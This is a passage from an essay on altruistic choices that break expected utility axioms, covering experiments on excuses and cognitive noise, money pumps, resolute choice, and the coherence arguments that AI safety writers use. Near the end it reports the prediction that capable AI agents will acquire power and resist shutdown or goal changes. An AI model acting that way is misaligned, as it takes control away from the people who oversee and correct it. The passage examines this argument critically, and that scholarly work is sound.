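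The students became more cautious about the charity's risks and less cautious about their own, which a general dislike of risk can't explain. Both changes led them to keep more money. Exley found a similar pattern when another student took the charity's place.

These choices can also break transitivity. Suppose Ann gives the following values:

| Lottery | Worth in Ann's own money | Worth as a sure donation |
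|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of $10 for Ann | $9 | $14 |
| 95% chance of $16 for the Red Cross | $7 | $14 |

The first column implies that she prefers her own lottery, and the second that she is indifferent, so no transitive ranking fits both. At this probability, 72 per cent of Exley's students valued the charity's lottery below their own when value was measured in their own money, and 63 per cent did not value it below their own when measured in donations. The two comparisons conflicted in this way for 42 per cent of the students.

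A replication supports only part of this. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, ran a shorter version of the experiment with 68 participants in Pittsburgh, using a local children's hospital as the charity. Participants again valued risky donations less when their own money was at stake, but the drop was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 9.8 in the original. The increase in the value they placed on their own lotteries was only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. Exley had also found that students who avoided learning whether a choice would hurt the charity marked down risky donations more, but Ahumada and colleagues found no such link. People do seem to use risk to a charity as an excuse, but there is little evidence that the same people make excuses across different tasks.

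Uncertainty about the odds can serve the same purpose. *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior* (Haisley and Weber, 2010) describes an experiment in which dictators chose between a fairly equal division and a less generous one that made the recipient's payment depend on a lottery. They chose the less generous division more often when the lottery was ambiguous, meaning they didn't know its odds, even though the recipient's real prospects were the same.

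People usually dislike ambiguity. As Ridout (2020) recounts in *A Model of Justification*, these participants also preferred a lottery with known odds to an ambiguous one when they chose directly between them. Those who had just made that choice tended not to favour the unfair option when it was ambiguous, perhaps because they could no longer pretend to like unknown odds. An experiment on charitable giving by Marie Claire Villeval and her co-authors found that excuses played a similar role under ambiguity and under ordinary risk.

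### How an orderly person can make cyclic choices

Ridout's model describes this behaviour formally. Ann has a true preference and a set of justifications, which are rankings she thinks a good and reasonable person might have. Her true preference and each justification are complete and transitive. From any menu, she considers only the options that come first in at least one justification, and picks the one she truly likes best.

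Ridout illustrates the model with a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues. Participants chose between two rooms showing films, with a stranger in a wheelchair sitting in one of them. They typically avoided the stranger when the rooms showed different films, but not when both showed the same one. Suppose Ann's true ranking is film 1 alone, then film 2 alone, then film 1 with the stranger. Every justification ranks film 1 with the stranger above film 1 alone, because avoiding the stranger would be unkind. The justifications differ on which film is better.

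| Menu | Ann's choice | Her justification |
|---|---|---|
| Film 1 alone, or film 2 alone | Film 1 alone | A good person might prefer film 1 |
| Film 2 alone, or film 1 with the stranger | Film 2 alone | A good person might prefer film 2 |
| Film 1 alone, or film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 with the stranger | She has no excuse for avoiding the stranger |

Her choices form a cycle, although her true preference and all her justifications are transitive. The model also predicts that she will choose film 2 alone from all three options, because no justification ranks film 1 alone first. Under the model, adding an option that she likes but can't justify never changes her choice, so finding someone whose choice did change would refute it.

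Excuses can also make choices depend on the menu without producing a cycle. In another of Ridout's examples, Ann divides $30 that she, Alan and Betty earned together. Alan earned more of it than Ann did, and Betty earned less.

| | Ann | Alan | Betty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | $12 | $12 | $6 |
| Division 2 | $10 | $14 | $6 |
| Division 3 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Ann likes division 1 best, then division 2. When only two divisions are on offer, she can justify choosing division 1 over division 2 because it is more equal, and over division 3 because it rewards performance. With all three on offer, someone who cared about equality would choose division 3 and someone who cared about performance would choose division 2. Nobody she considers reasonable would choose division 1, so she chooses division 2 and, like Sen's dinner guest, violates property α.

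In the version of the model that Ridout applies to Exley's results, the true preference and the justifications all obey expected utility, but the justifications differ in their attitude to risk. Ann can keep a sure $7.50 instead of giving the Red Cross a 95 per cent chance of $16, because a very cautious person might do the same. Ridout assumes that every justification values a dollar for the charity at least as highly as a dollar for oneself. That seems too strict, since 87 per cent of the students in Exley's main sample preferred a sure $10 for themselves to a sure $10 donation, a choice that involved no risk. The model could still fit if it allowed justifications that favour oneself to some extent. Ridout also expects people who make several choices in a row to stick to one justification, but Exley's students changed their attitude to risk within a single session.

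This version cannot explain the main violations of independence. In Ridout's theorem, mixing every option on a menu with the same lottery never changes the choice. An excuse-maker of this kind violates transitivity, but her choice doesn't depend on what would happen if a coin landed the other way. Ann's choice does in Fudenberg and Levine's example, where heads would bring her $1,000. This version also cannot describe a mother who gives up a bite of the treat to toss a coin for it.

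Suppose the mother secretly favours Abby but tosses the coin to look fair, because she believes that no decent parent would hand over the treat without a draw. The general version of the model, which doesn't require the justifications to obey expected utility, could describe her. But this explanation assumes that she thinks good and reasonable people want a fair draw, so it can't show that wanting one is unreasonable.

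Self-interest also doesn't explain the experiments on sharing chances well. Andreoni and colleagues' participants had nothing to gain. In the dictator games with one winner, someone looking for an excuse to be selfish would have kept all her chances.

### Misreading the numbers

People can make mistakes without a selfish motive. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* sets out the hypothesis that the brain represents information imprecisely because its resources are limited. This imprecision could explain many of the anomalies behavioural economists have documented. Witzig (2024) applies this idea to giving in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*.

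In Witzig's model, Ann can either take one sum for herself or give another sum to Ben. If β is the weight she puts on Ben's money and 1 − β the weight on her own, she takes her sum when

her sum ÷ Ben's sum > β ÷ (1 − β).

With β = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.43. If the choice is between €4 for herself and €10 for Ben, the ratio is 0.4, so she gives him the €10.

Now suppose Ann perceives the sums imprecisely. A sensible response is to combine what she sees with what she expects to see:

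log of her estimate = α × log of the ratio she perceives + (1 − α) × log of the ratio she expects.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when her perception is noisier. If α is 0.8 and she expects the two sums to be equal, she will typically treat a ratio of 0.4 as about 0.48. This is above her threshold, so she takes the €4. She looks more selfish, although she cares about Ben just as much as before. If she expected her own sum to be much smaller than Ben's, noise could make her look more generous. Noise in how she perceives her own values can also affect her choices.

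Witzig tested the model with 300 students in Mainz, who each made 240 choices of this kind. Half saw plain amounts, while the other half had to add two numbers for each payment, such as €3.52 + €1.14 instead of €4.66. The sums made students less responsive to the stakes. For example, when their own payment was zero, they took it 3.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent in the group with plain amounts. Such a choice gives nobody any money, so it is almost certainly a mistake.

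The sums also made students look more generous. Students who saw sums chose their own payment 42.9 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent for those who saw plain amounts. The ratio of their own payment to the other person's at which the average student was indifferent rose from 0.47 to 0.53. Offered €5 for themselves or €10 for someone else, the average student would therefore lean towards taking if shown plain amounts and towards giving if shown sums. Mixing the two formats in one experiment could produce reversals that have nothing to do with altruism.

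In a second task, the students saw the same pairs of numbers but only had to say whether the first was larger than half the second, with no one else's money involved. Those who saw sums were again less responsive and chose the first number less often. That number had been their own payment in the first task, so their apparent generosity there probably came from how they read the numbers. It is less certain exactly how noise produced the shift, because the choices about giving fitted a wide range of expectations about the payments, and Witzig needed the number task to narrow them down.

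Witzig concludes that estimates of social preferences are likely to be biased if they ignore noise. Researchers usually repeat each choice to tell a cycle from a mistake. Repetition averages out random errors, but it doesn't solve this problem because Ann's expectations can push her estimate in the same direction every time.

Noise is a less convincing explanation of the ticket experiment. Participants who faced a computer's 8–2 split often chose exactly 2–8, which requires only counting to ten. Imprecise perception might pull their choices towards a familiar division such as 5–5, but it doesn't explain why they compensated the unlucky household so accurately.

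Some apparent mistakes are excuses. *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2024) reports three sets of experiments, with thousands of participants, in which people justified their behaviour by the possibility that they were confused. Some of the errors were well-known biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways a judgement. A 2019 version of the paper found that the errors disappeared or became much rarer when people had no selfish reason to make them. Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister, in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reproduced all the results from the original data and code. This checks the calculations but doesn't test whether new participants would behave the same way. Witzig's students don't fit the pattern of selfish errors, because they could have miscalculated the sums in their own favour but gave more instead.

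### Choices that people stand by

A violation looks more like a considered preference if people keep making it after gaining experience, accept a loss for it and can defend it. In the ticket experiment, many participants accepted a loss to keep a balanced division, but the households, not the participants, bore that loss.

Their explanations are also limited evidence, because many of them defended two conflicting divisions in the same way. People can sincerely defend each of two choices without noticing that the choices clash.

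Experience doesn't guarantee that people will notice their violations either. When Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants faced the same lotteries five times, violations of independence fell only slightly. But nobody had explained the axiom to them, so those who kept violating it hadn't necessarily rejected it.

Other researchers have confronted people with the conflict. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed participants written arguments for and against Savage's version of independence, using problems like Allais's, and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom kept their choices. In 2022 the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck published results more favourable to the axioms. They asked participants which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When a participant's choice conflicted with an axiom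 she had endorsed, she could reconsider both. Many changed their choice to fit the axiom.

The difference may be partly due to method. Slovic and Tversky's participants read a case for each side, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's had endorsed a rule before they saw what it implied. Neither study involved altruistic choices. Someone who, like Diamond, accepts independence only for a person's own affairs could change her answer to Allais's problem and still want to toss a coin for the treat.

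An altruistic version could let Ann give $10 to Alan, give it to Betty, or pay 20 cents of her own money to choose between them by a fair coin toss. If she pays for the toss, she reads one argument that it can only lead to results she could have chosen for free, and another that the loser will at least have had a chance. Ann then chooses again in private. A comparison group would read something unrelated, since some people will change their minds anyway.

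The experimenter should also ask Ann why she made her final choice. If she keeps the coin, she might reject independence by saying that the value of a lottery doesn't depend only on the values of its outcomes. Or she might say that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from being passed over. In that case she accepts independence and objects to how the experimenter described the outcomes.

Asking people to reflect on their choices isn't enough to show whether a violation is a mistake, an excuse or a considered preference, because they may defend a mistake out of stubbornness or change a considered choice to please the experimenter. Researchers would also need to vary Ann's stake, the difficulty of the choice and the loss from the violation.

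| Change to the experiment | If the violation is an excuse | If it is a mistake | If it is a considered preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has nothing to gain | It disappears | It remains | It remains |
| The amounts and chances are easier to understand | It remains, unless confusion was the excuse | It becomes rarer | It remains |
| The violation costs Ann money | It disappears once the cost exceeds what she gains | It may remain if she doesn't notice the cost | She pays up to some limit |
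| Ann reads the arguments on both sides | She may look for another excuse | She changes her choice | She keeps her choice and can explain it |

Letting Ann act through an agent would be a further check. Ridout cites a 2010 experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people made blatantly selfish decisions when someone else carried them out. If Ann stopped valuing donations less for being risky once an agent handled her money, and kept everything, her apparent dislike of the charity's risk was an excuse. If she still paid for a fair draw between two strangers when an agent would toss the coin, it would be less likely that she paid because she wanted to look fair.

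## Whether an altruist who breaks the axioms can be exploited

An altruist who rejects one of the axioms after careful thought may still be open to exploitation. Defenders of expected utility argue that anyone who breaks transitivity or independence will, in some situation, pay for something she could have had for free. They usually argue this with a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave her with what she started with and less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends such arguments for all four VNM axioms, though he admits that the one for continuity is only "almost" a money-pump argument.

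### Three trades around a cycle

Suppose Ann follows the majority when she divides $18 among three strangers, Alan, Betty and Chico. As in the test for cycles, they get $9, $6 and $3 respectively under split 1, $3, $9 and $6 under split 2, and $6, $3 and $9 under split 3. Split 1 is in place. Ann has $20 of her own, and a trader offers to change the split for $1 each time.

1. Ann pays $1 to replace split 1 with split 2, which is better for Betty and Chico.
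2. She pays $1 to replace split 2 with split 3, which is better for Alan and Chico.
3. She pays $1 to replace split 3 with split 1, which is better for Alan and Betty.

The strangers get exactly what they would have got anyway, Ann has $17 left, and the trader can start again.

The money pump works only if Ann considers each trade in isolation, will pay $1 to satisfy each strict preference, and does not foresee the series of trades.

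The size of the fee matters little, but Gustafsson assumes that Ann would pay at least a tiny amount to satisfy any strict preference. This assumption would fail if she followed the majority only when the splits cost her the same. She would then refuse every fee, so no trader could take her money.

Foresight is a better defence. Suppose Ann knows that three offers are coming and that the series ends as soon as she refuses one. She can reason backwards from the last offer. If she reached it, she would pay to move from split 3 to split 1. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with split 1 and $3 in fees, while refusing it would leave her with split 2, which she prefers, and only $1 in fees. Since she would refuse the second offer, accepting the first gets her split 2 for $1. She prefers that to keeping split 1, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

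### A pump that survives foresight

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this defence with a different series of offers. Split 1 is again in place, and Ann knows the whole series in advance. This time the trader stops making offers as soon as Ann accepts one.

| Offer | If Ann accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | She keeps split 1 and pays $1 | She will end up with split 3 | Accepts |
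| Second | She gets split 3 for free | She will end up with split 2 | Accepts |
| Third | She gets split 2 for free | She keeps split 1 for free | Accepts |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. Ann would accept the third offer because she prefers split 2 to split 1. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between splits 3 and 2, and she prefers split 3. At the first offer she is choosing between paying $1 for split 1 and getting split 3, and she prefers to pay. Yet she could have kept split 1 without paying by refusing all three offers.

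One weakness of earlier pumps aimed at people with foresight was that they relied on Ann to keep trusting her own good sense after making an irrational choice. The new pump requires a less demanding assumption, because at every stage the choice that her preferences recommend ends the series. If her preferences between the splits stay the same when the sums of money change slightly, a longer version can cost her more than $1,000,000.

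One could reply that Ann makes no mistake at the first offer, since she can't force herself to refuse the later ones. Gustafsson agrees that paying is the rational choice for someone with her preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because she could trust herself to keep split 1 if they didn't form a cycle.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed in 2017 that people with cyclic preferences could regulate their own choices by following a rule. Under this rule, Ann would, where possible, avoid any first step that could lead, through further permitted steps, to something she would never pick from the full list of options. She would never pick "split 1 less $1" from a list that also contained split 1, so she would refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that the rule does not affect the reasoning in the table. Given what Ann can predict about her later choices, refusing still gets her split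 3, which she likes less than what she would get by paying the $1.

Some evidence also suggests that people do not let anyone money-pump them repeatedly. Gustafsson doesn't regard this as a problem for his argument, because if Ann notices the pump and changes her preferences to stop it, she has accepted that they were faulty.

Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. On Taurek's view, Ann has no preference between using her drug to save both Aaron and Alex and using it to save Betty, or between saving Betty and saving Aaron alone. If she switched from the first plan to the second and then to the third, Alex would die without anyone else being saved instead. Each switch is permissible, but she has no reason to make either. She can protect Alex by leaving a plan only for one she prefers. Gustafsson replies that someone who doesn't prefer her plan to the alternative does nothing irrational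 by leaving it. He may be right, but she loses nothing she values by following this rule, and it blocks his money-pump argument for completeness.

### The mother tosses again

Violating independence can cost an altruist just as much. The mother doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she prefers a fair toss to choosing one of them. Suppose each toss costs $1 and is worth $2.50 to her. She pays for a toss and Abby wins. If she now considers only what can still happen, she faces the same choice as before, between giving one child the treat for certain and giving both an even chance. She still prefers the even chance, so she pays for another toss. Whoever wins, she faces that choice again, and she keeps paying until she runs out of money.

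The mother's decision tree starts with three branches: give Abby the treat, give it to Sam, or pay for a coin toss. The first two branches end there. The third leads to heads or tails, and each of these leads to a new choice between the same three branches. After Abby wins a toss, the tree ahead of the mother is therefore the same as it was at the start. If she must make the same choice whenever the same tree lies ahead, the toss she has already made gives her no reason to stop.

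Machina calls this premise consequentialism. The premise is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on past risks. It differs from the moral theory of the same name, which judges acts by their results. Someone who accepts that theory could still count "Sam lost a fair draw" as a result.

An agent is dynamically consistent if she carries out the plan she made at the start. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) returns to this approach and covers all finite decision trees.

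The example in which heads brings Ann $1,000 and Ben nothing shows why the two conditions have this effect. Ann plans to choose (7, 7) on tails, although she prefers (8, 5) when both are certain. If the coin lands tails and she considers only what can still happen, she is choosing between two certain allocations, so she takes (8, 5) and abandons her plan. To carry out the plan, she has to give some weight to a result that didn't happen. Only someone whose preferences satisfy independence can always avoid this conflict.

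### Short-sighted, foresighted and resolute

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of making a series of choices. A short-sighted person makes each choice as if it were her last, like the mother who keeps paying for tosses. A foresighted person predicts what she will do later and plans around it. A resolute person chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even when she would choose differently if she considered only the remaining options. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book.

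Foresight limits what the mother spends, but it can also stop her from being fair. Suppose she can buy only a limited number of tosses. She still considers only what can still happen, but she now predicts her own later choices.

| Tosses left | What she would do after the next toss | Total cost of tossing now | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand over the treat | $1 | Toss |
| 2 | Toss once more | $2 | Toss |
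| 3 | Toss twice more | $3 | Hand over the treat |
| 4 | Hand over the treat | $1 | Toss |

If she can buy three tosses, she buys none, because she knows that the first would lead to two more and a fair draw isn't worth $3 to her. Sam then gets no chance, even though a single toss would have been worth $1.50 more to her than it cost. If she can buy four, she tosses once and stops. Whether Sam gets a chance therefore depends on how many tosses are for sale, which has nothing to do with fairness.

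If there is no limit on the number of tosses, the mother can't reason back from the last one. But as Gustafsson argues about endless trades in general, rationality can't require a person with foresight to accept every offer. If the mother knew she would go on tossing for ever, she would refuse to pay for the first toss.

Foresight also doesn't protect Ann from paying for something she could have had for free. Suppose she plans to choose (7, 7) on tails. Before the toss, a trader offers to make that plan binding for $1, which she must pay however the coin lands. If she refuses, she can still switch to (8, 5) on tails. The scores come from her earlier square-root formula.

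| What Ann does | Heads | Tails | Score before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to pay and keeps to her plan | (1000, 0) | (7, 7) | 23.19 |
| Pays $1 to make the plan binding | (999, 0) | (6, 7) | 23.16 |
| Refuses to pay and switches on tails | (1000, 0) | (8, 5) | 23.08 |

If Ann looks only forward, she knows that she will switch, so she cannot get the first row. Because she prefers the second row to the third, she pays. However the coin lands, she has $1 less than if she had kept to her plan. This is Gustafsson's money pump for independence, applied to Ann's concern for Ben.

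A resolute Ann would refuse to pay and then choose (7, 7) on tails. A resolute mother would toss once and give the treat to the winner. Neither loses anything to the trader. The difficulty is explaining why keeping to their plans is rational.

### Whether Sam has had his chance

Machina answers that the mother can tell Sam he has had his chance. A risk that someone has already borne still matters, just as a meal that someone has already eaten affects whether she wants another. The mother wanted both children to have a chance, and they have now had one, so she no longer has her original reason to toss the coin.

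Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice is generally irrational. If the mother still prefers another toss after Abby wins, then giving Abby the treat means acting against her own preference at the moment of choice. If she gets rid of that preference to keep to the plan, she concedes that the preference was faulty. She might instead make herself unable to toss again, but that option was not in the original tree, and a trader could charge her for it. She might also care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson finds this irrational too, since merely having made a plan gives her no reason to follow it.

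These objections have less force against the mother than they first seem. She gives Abby the treat because Abby won it fairly, so she doesn't have to resist a desire for another toss or value plans for their own sake. Gustafsson himself accepts this defence, provided that Abby getting the treat fairly and Abby getting it unfairly count as different final outcomes. He argues that they must if the mother's preference for the toss is rational. On this description, she satisfies independence and a trader cannot pump her. He and Machina therefore agree that she may stop after one toss, but disagree over whether this means that the past matters or that the outcomes were badly described.

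Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why the mother still has a reason to respect the coin toss after it lands. If a chance is good for a child in itself, a fair toss benefits both children, whoever wins. But the mother provides that benefit only if she respects the result. If she would toss again after Abby wins but stop after Sam wins, Sam's overall chance is three-quarters and Abby's is one-quarter. When Abby wins, the mother therefore prefers to give Abby the treat, and she can predict at the start that she will. On this view, a person can be both foresighted and resolute.

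The argument from unequal chances doesn't apply if the mother would toss again whoever won, because both children would still have an even chance overall. The objection to the second toss is then that it costs $1 without making the draw fairer. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another possible reason, that the treat belongs to Abby once she has won it. This would rule out a second toss even if it were free.

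*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a more general objection to arguments from a series of choices. The most compelling of these arguments is that people who break independence end up badly off by their own standards. But if someone values a certain kind of lottery for itself, not only for its possible outcomes, their standards include that value. The mother who pays $1 for one toss gets what she paid for. The objection helps her less if she pays for 20 tosses, unless the later ones also give her something she values.

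Ann's reason for keeping to her plan is less obvious than the mother's. On tails, she has to make a sacrifice she would not normally make, because of what would have happened on heads. She could reason that Ben was entitled to better terms on tails in return for his bad prospects on heads. If she switches to (8, 5), she has had her chance of $1,000 but withheld what she planned to give him for it. If she finds this convincing, she will want to choose (7, 7) when the time comes and needs no binding contract. But if she thinks Ben lost nothing because the coin landed tails, she will want to switch, and the trader can charge her for a contract that prevents it.

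The mother's defence also doesn't cover everyone who shares out chances. In Andreoni and colleagues' ticket experiment, many participants undid their own compensation once they knew which tickets were still in play, so they didn't treat the household's earlier chance as decisive.

### The couple who might move to California

In Ann's case, the question is whether people should honour a plan after the circumstances it was made for have changed. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives a similar example in which the agent is a married couple. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get an important job in California. He would much prefer that to either city, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California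 if he gets the job and, because that outcome is so good for Bob, to Atlanta if he doesn't.

Garrabrant proposes a rule that allows this kind of fairness. In a simple version, the couple multiply Alice's expected utility by Bob's and choose the option with the highest product. The following numbers fit his story.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 | 16 |
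| California | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.4 | 36.96 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 4 | 8.8 | 35.2 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta when the outcome is certain, but prefer Atlanta when each city is mixed with the same chance of California. This violates independence, and Garrabrant concludes that the axiom is wrong.

He then considers how someone might try to exploit the couple. Suppose they choose the policy that includes Atlanta, and Bob doesn't get the job. A trader then offers to let them move to Boston instead for a penny. If they considered only the outcomes that were still possible, they would compare 16 with 12 and pay.

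Garrabrant replies that they don't want to switch. They decided on a policy in advance, and they still take into account the possible world in which Bob gets his job, even though they now know it isn't the actual one. He calls such agents updateless because they don't let the news that California is impossible fully change how they choose. They refuse the penny trade, so the trader gets nothing.

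The reply is convincing when Alice and Bob have made an agreement. Alice was prepared to move to California for Bob's career, and it would be unfair for him to take the benefit of that policy and then refuse to accept its downside. But Garrabrant thinks that even if the couple had never considered what to do if the job fell through, they might reasonably follow the policy they would have chosen if they had thought about it earlier. Bob would then give up Boston even though they had made no agreement.

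It is also unclear how far back in time they should go to judge the policy. Suppose that, before Bob applied, his chance of getting the job was only 10 per cent. With the numbers in the table, the policy that includes Boston then scores 18.4 and the one that includes Atlanta scores 16.24, so they should move to Boston. The right city therefore depends on the moment from which they judge the policy, and Garrabrant's example gives no reason to prefer one moment to another. For the mother, the natural moment is when she decides who gets the treat, because that is when she owes her children equal treatment.

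### Giving up consequentialism

A 2026 LessWrong post, *On The Independence Axiom*, turns this kind of reply into a general case against independence. It compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before finding that geometry could be consistent without it. According to the post, Hammond's theorem shows that independence is sufficient for avoiding exploitation, but not that it is necessary. An agent who violates independence can remain dynamically consistent by giving up consequentialism. She then carries out her plans, so a trader cannot make her pay for changing them.

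The logical point is correct, but the post also claims that foresighted agents are immune to money pumps because they never make a plan that they will later abandon. One reader pointed out that this is false on the usual definition, under which an agent is pumped if she pays for something she knew she could have kept for free. Ann is pumped in this sense when she pays $1 for a binding plan. The same reader objected that the post doesn't address Gustafsson's arguments against resolute choice.

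Another reader argued that the post's examples don't show why anyone should give up consequentialism. The main example is an agent who bets to maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth. The post calls her resolute because she keeps to one strategy, but an agent who maximises expected utility also keeps to her plans. In the standard case, maximising growth also amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is a form of expected utility and satisfies independence. A third reader disliked resolute choice because it gives a special status to the time when the agent fixes her strategy, which is also the difficulty with Garrabrant's couple.

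Concern for fairness supports the post's conclusion better than the post's own examples do. The mother stops after one toss because the coin has already been tossed, and most people would find it strange if she ignored that. A person who bets to grow her wealth has no comparable reason to care about a coin that has already landed.

### Who bears the loss

Money pumps usually involve a self-interested agent, who bears the loss herself. When the agent is an altruist, the loss may fall on other people. In the first pump, Ann pays the fees and the strangers lose nothing, but the trader could instead take $1 from each stranger for every change of split.

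| | Alan | Betty | Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (split 1) | $9 | $6 | $3 |
| After one trade (split 2, less $1 each) | $2 | $8 | $5 |
| After two trades (split 3, less $2 each) | $4 | $1 | $7 |
| After three trades (split 1, less $3 each) | $6 | $3 | $0 |

Two of the three strangers gain from each trade, so Ann approves all of them. By the end, every stranger has lost $3 and Chico has nothing. Ann can't dismiss these losses as worth accepting for her principles, because she follows the majority for the strangers' sake and all three would rather she had left the money alone.

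The mother's case changes in the same way if each toss uses up a bite of the treat instead of costing her $1. If she keeps tossing, her children have equal chances, but the treat runs out and neither gets any. She could say that fairness was worth the money to her, but the children are the ones who lose the bites, and neither of them gains from the later tosses.

Keeping to a fair plan can also leave the recipients with less. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a benefactor who can either give one person a good or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets a slightly smaller one. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. After the toss, she could still give the whole good to the first person. If she keeps to her plan, the winner gets a little less than the first person would have. Nobody has exploited her, since she knew about this loss at the start and accepted it to give both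 of the others a chance.

Sometimes Ben benefits when Ann pays the fee. If she pays $1 to make her plan binding, he gets $7 on tails, instead of the $5 he would get if she refused to pay and then switched. The trader has still exploited her, because she could have given Ben the same $7 without paying the fee by keeping to her plan.

A fee may not count as a loss for some altruists. Gustafsson notes that money has no special connection with rationality, and that a money pump has to leave the agent worse off in some respect that she cares about. Suppose Ann values every dollar equally, whoever has it. Paying the trader $1 is then no loss by her standards, because it only moves a dollar from one person to another, and the trader would have to destroy the money to exploit her.

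## What altruism shows about coherence arguments

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue about what rationality requires. Some writers on AI safety use them in a coherence argument to predict how highly capable agents will behave. If agents who break the axioms accept avoidable losses, and highly capable agents avoid such losses, then highly capable agents should act as expected utility maximisers, whatever they want. An altruist who breaks an axiom and loses nothing by it would be a counterexample to the first premise.

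### The argument and its use

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none. The argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences fit no expected utility function, the agent will sometimes choose a dominated strategy.
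2. Sufficiently capable agents do not choose dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, the preferences of sufficiently capable agents fit some expected utility function.

People who use the argument typically go on to predict that such agents will pursue goals, acquire power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down or change what they want. These predictions are why the argument matters to people who worry about advanced AI.

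Yudkowsky's claim is more cautious than the premises alone. He accepts that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. But if a machine is so capable that people can't catch it making circular choices, he thinks they should treat its preferences as at least approximately consistent, "by default and barring special cases".

One of his main examples is an altruist named Robert, who runs a hospital with $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he could have saved 29 more people with the same money. To leave no such improvement available, he has to act as if a life had a consistent price. He might, for example, accept everything that saves a life for less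 than $500,000 and refuse everything that costs more per life.

The case comes from a psychology experiment in which most participants were angry at Robert for even considering the question. But he doesn't have to value money at all, since the price only reflects the other lives the money could save. The rule is approximate, because a good option may cost more than he has left.

Robert may give some lives more weight than others, as long as he does so consistently. Suppose his budget would save eight 70-year-olds and one child. He gives up the eight to save two more children, then gives up one child to save two 70-year-olds, and another child to save three more. He ends up saving five 70-year-olds and one child, so three more people die than under his original plan and nobody gains. His first decision treats a child as worth at least four 70-year-olds, but his second treats a child as worth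 at most two.

These examples involve no risk. For gambles, Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's problem, in which someone pays a penny to switch gambles before a coin toss and another penny to switch back afterwards. She pays the second penny only if she abandons her plan after the coin lands.

Benja Fallenstein argues for the same conclusion in *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), but was not fully convinced by money pumps, because an agent might break an axiom only where nobody could exploit it. Fallenstein instead asks what it takes to steer the future in a consistent direction. In the thought experiment, you hand your decisions to a perfect reasoner, which chooses once among complete plans for every situation you might face, so you have to tell it how to rank the plans.

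Fallenstein gives the usual defence of independence, using a choice between betting on heads for $10,000 and on tails for $100. A 3 per cent chance that the organiser will cancel the bet and send you a book instead is no reason to stop preferring heads. This is convincing because nobody thinks the book affects how good it is to win $10,000. The couple who might move to California also choose a complete plan, but they think fairness makes what Bob owes Alice if they stay depend on what he would get in California.

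### Why the VNM theorem is not enough

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first premise, including the several "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety had cited for it.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| VNM theorem | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they obey the four axioms | It does not mention losses |
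| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if they obey certain other axioms | They do not mention losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
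| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The VNM theorem is a representation theorem, meaning it connects a set of axioms to a formula. So if the mother breaks independence, no utility function over who gets the treat fits her preferences. The theorem doesn't show that anyone can take her money. That would require a money pump, which rests on further assumptions, such as that she considers only what can still happen. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument.

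Thornley mainly challenges completeness. On Taurek's view, Ann could switch from saving Aaron and Alex to saving Betty, and then to saving Aaron alone. Thornley proposes a rule to prevent this: never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, Ann may switch to saving Betty but may not then switch to saving Aaron alone.

The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made Ann act against her preferences. Thornley shows that it never does, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can predict both the offers and her own choices. The proof supposes the opposite:

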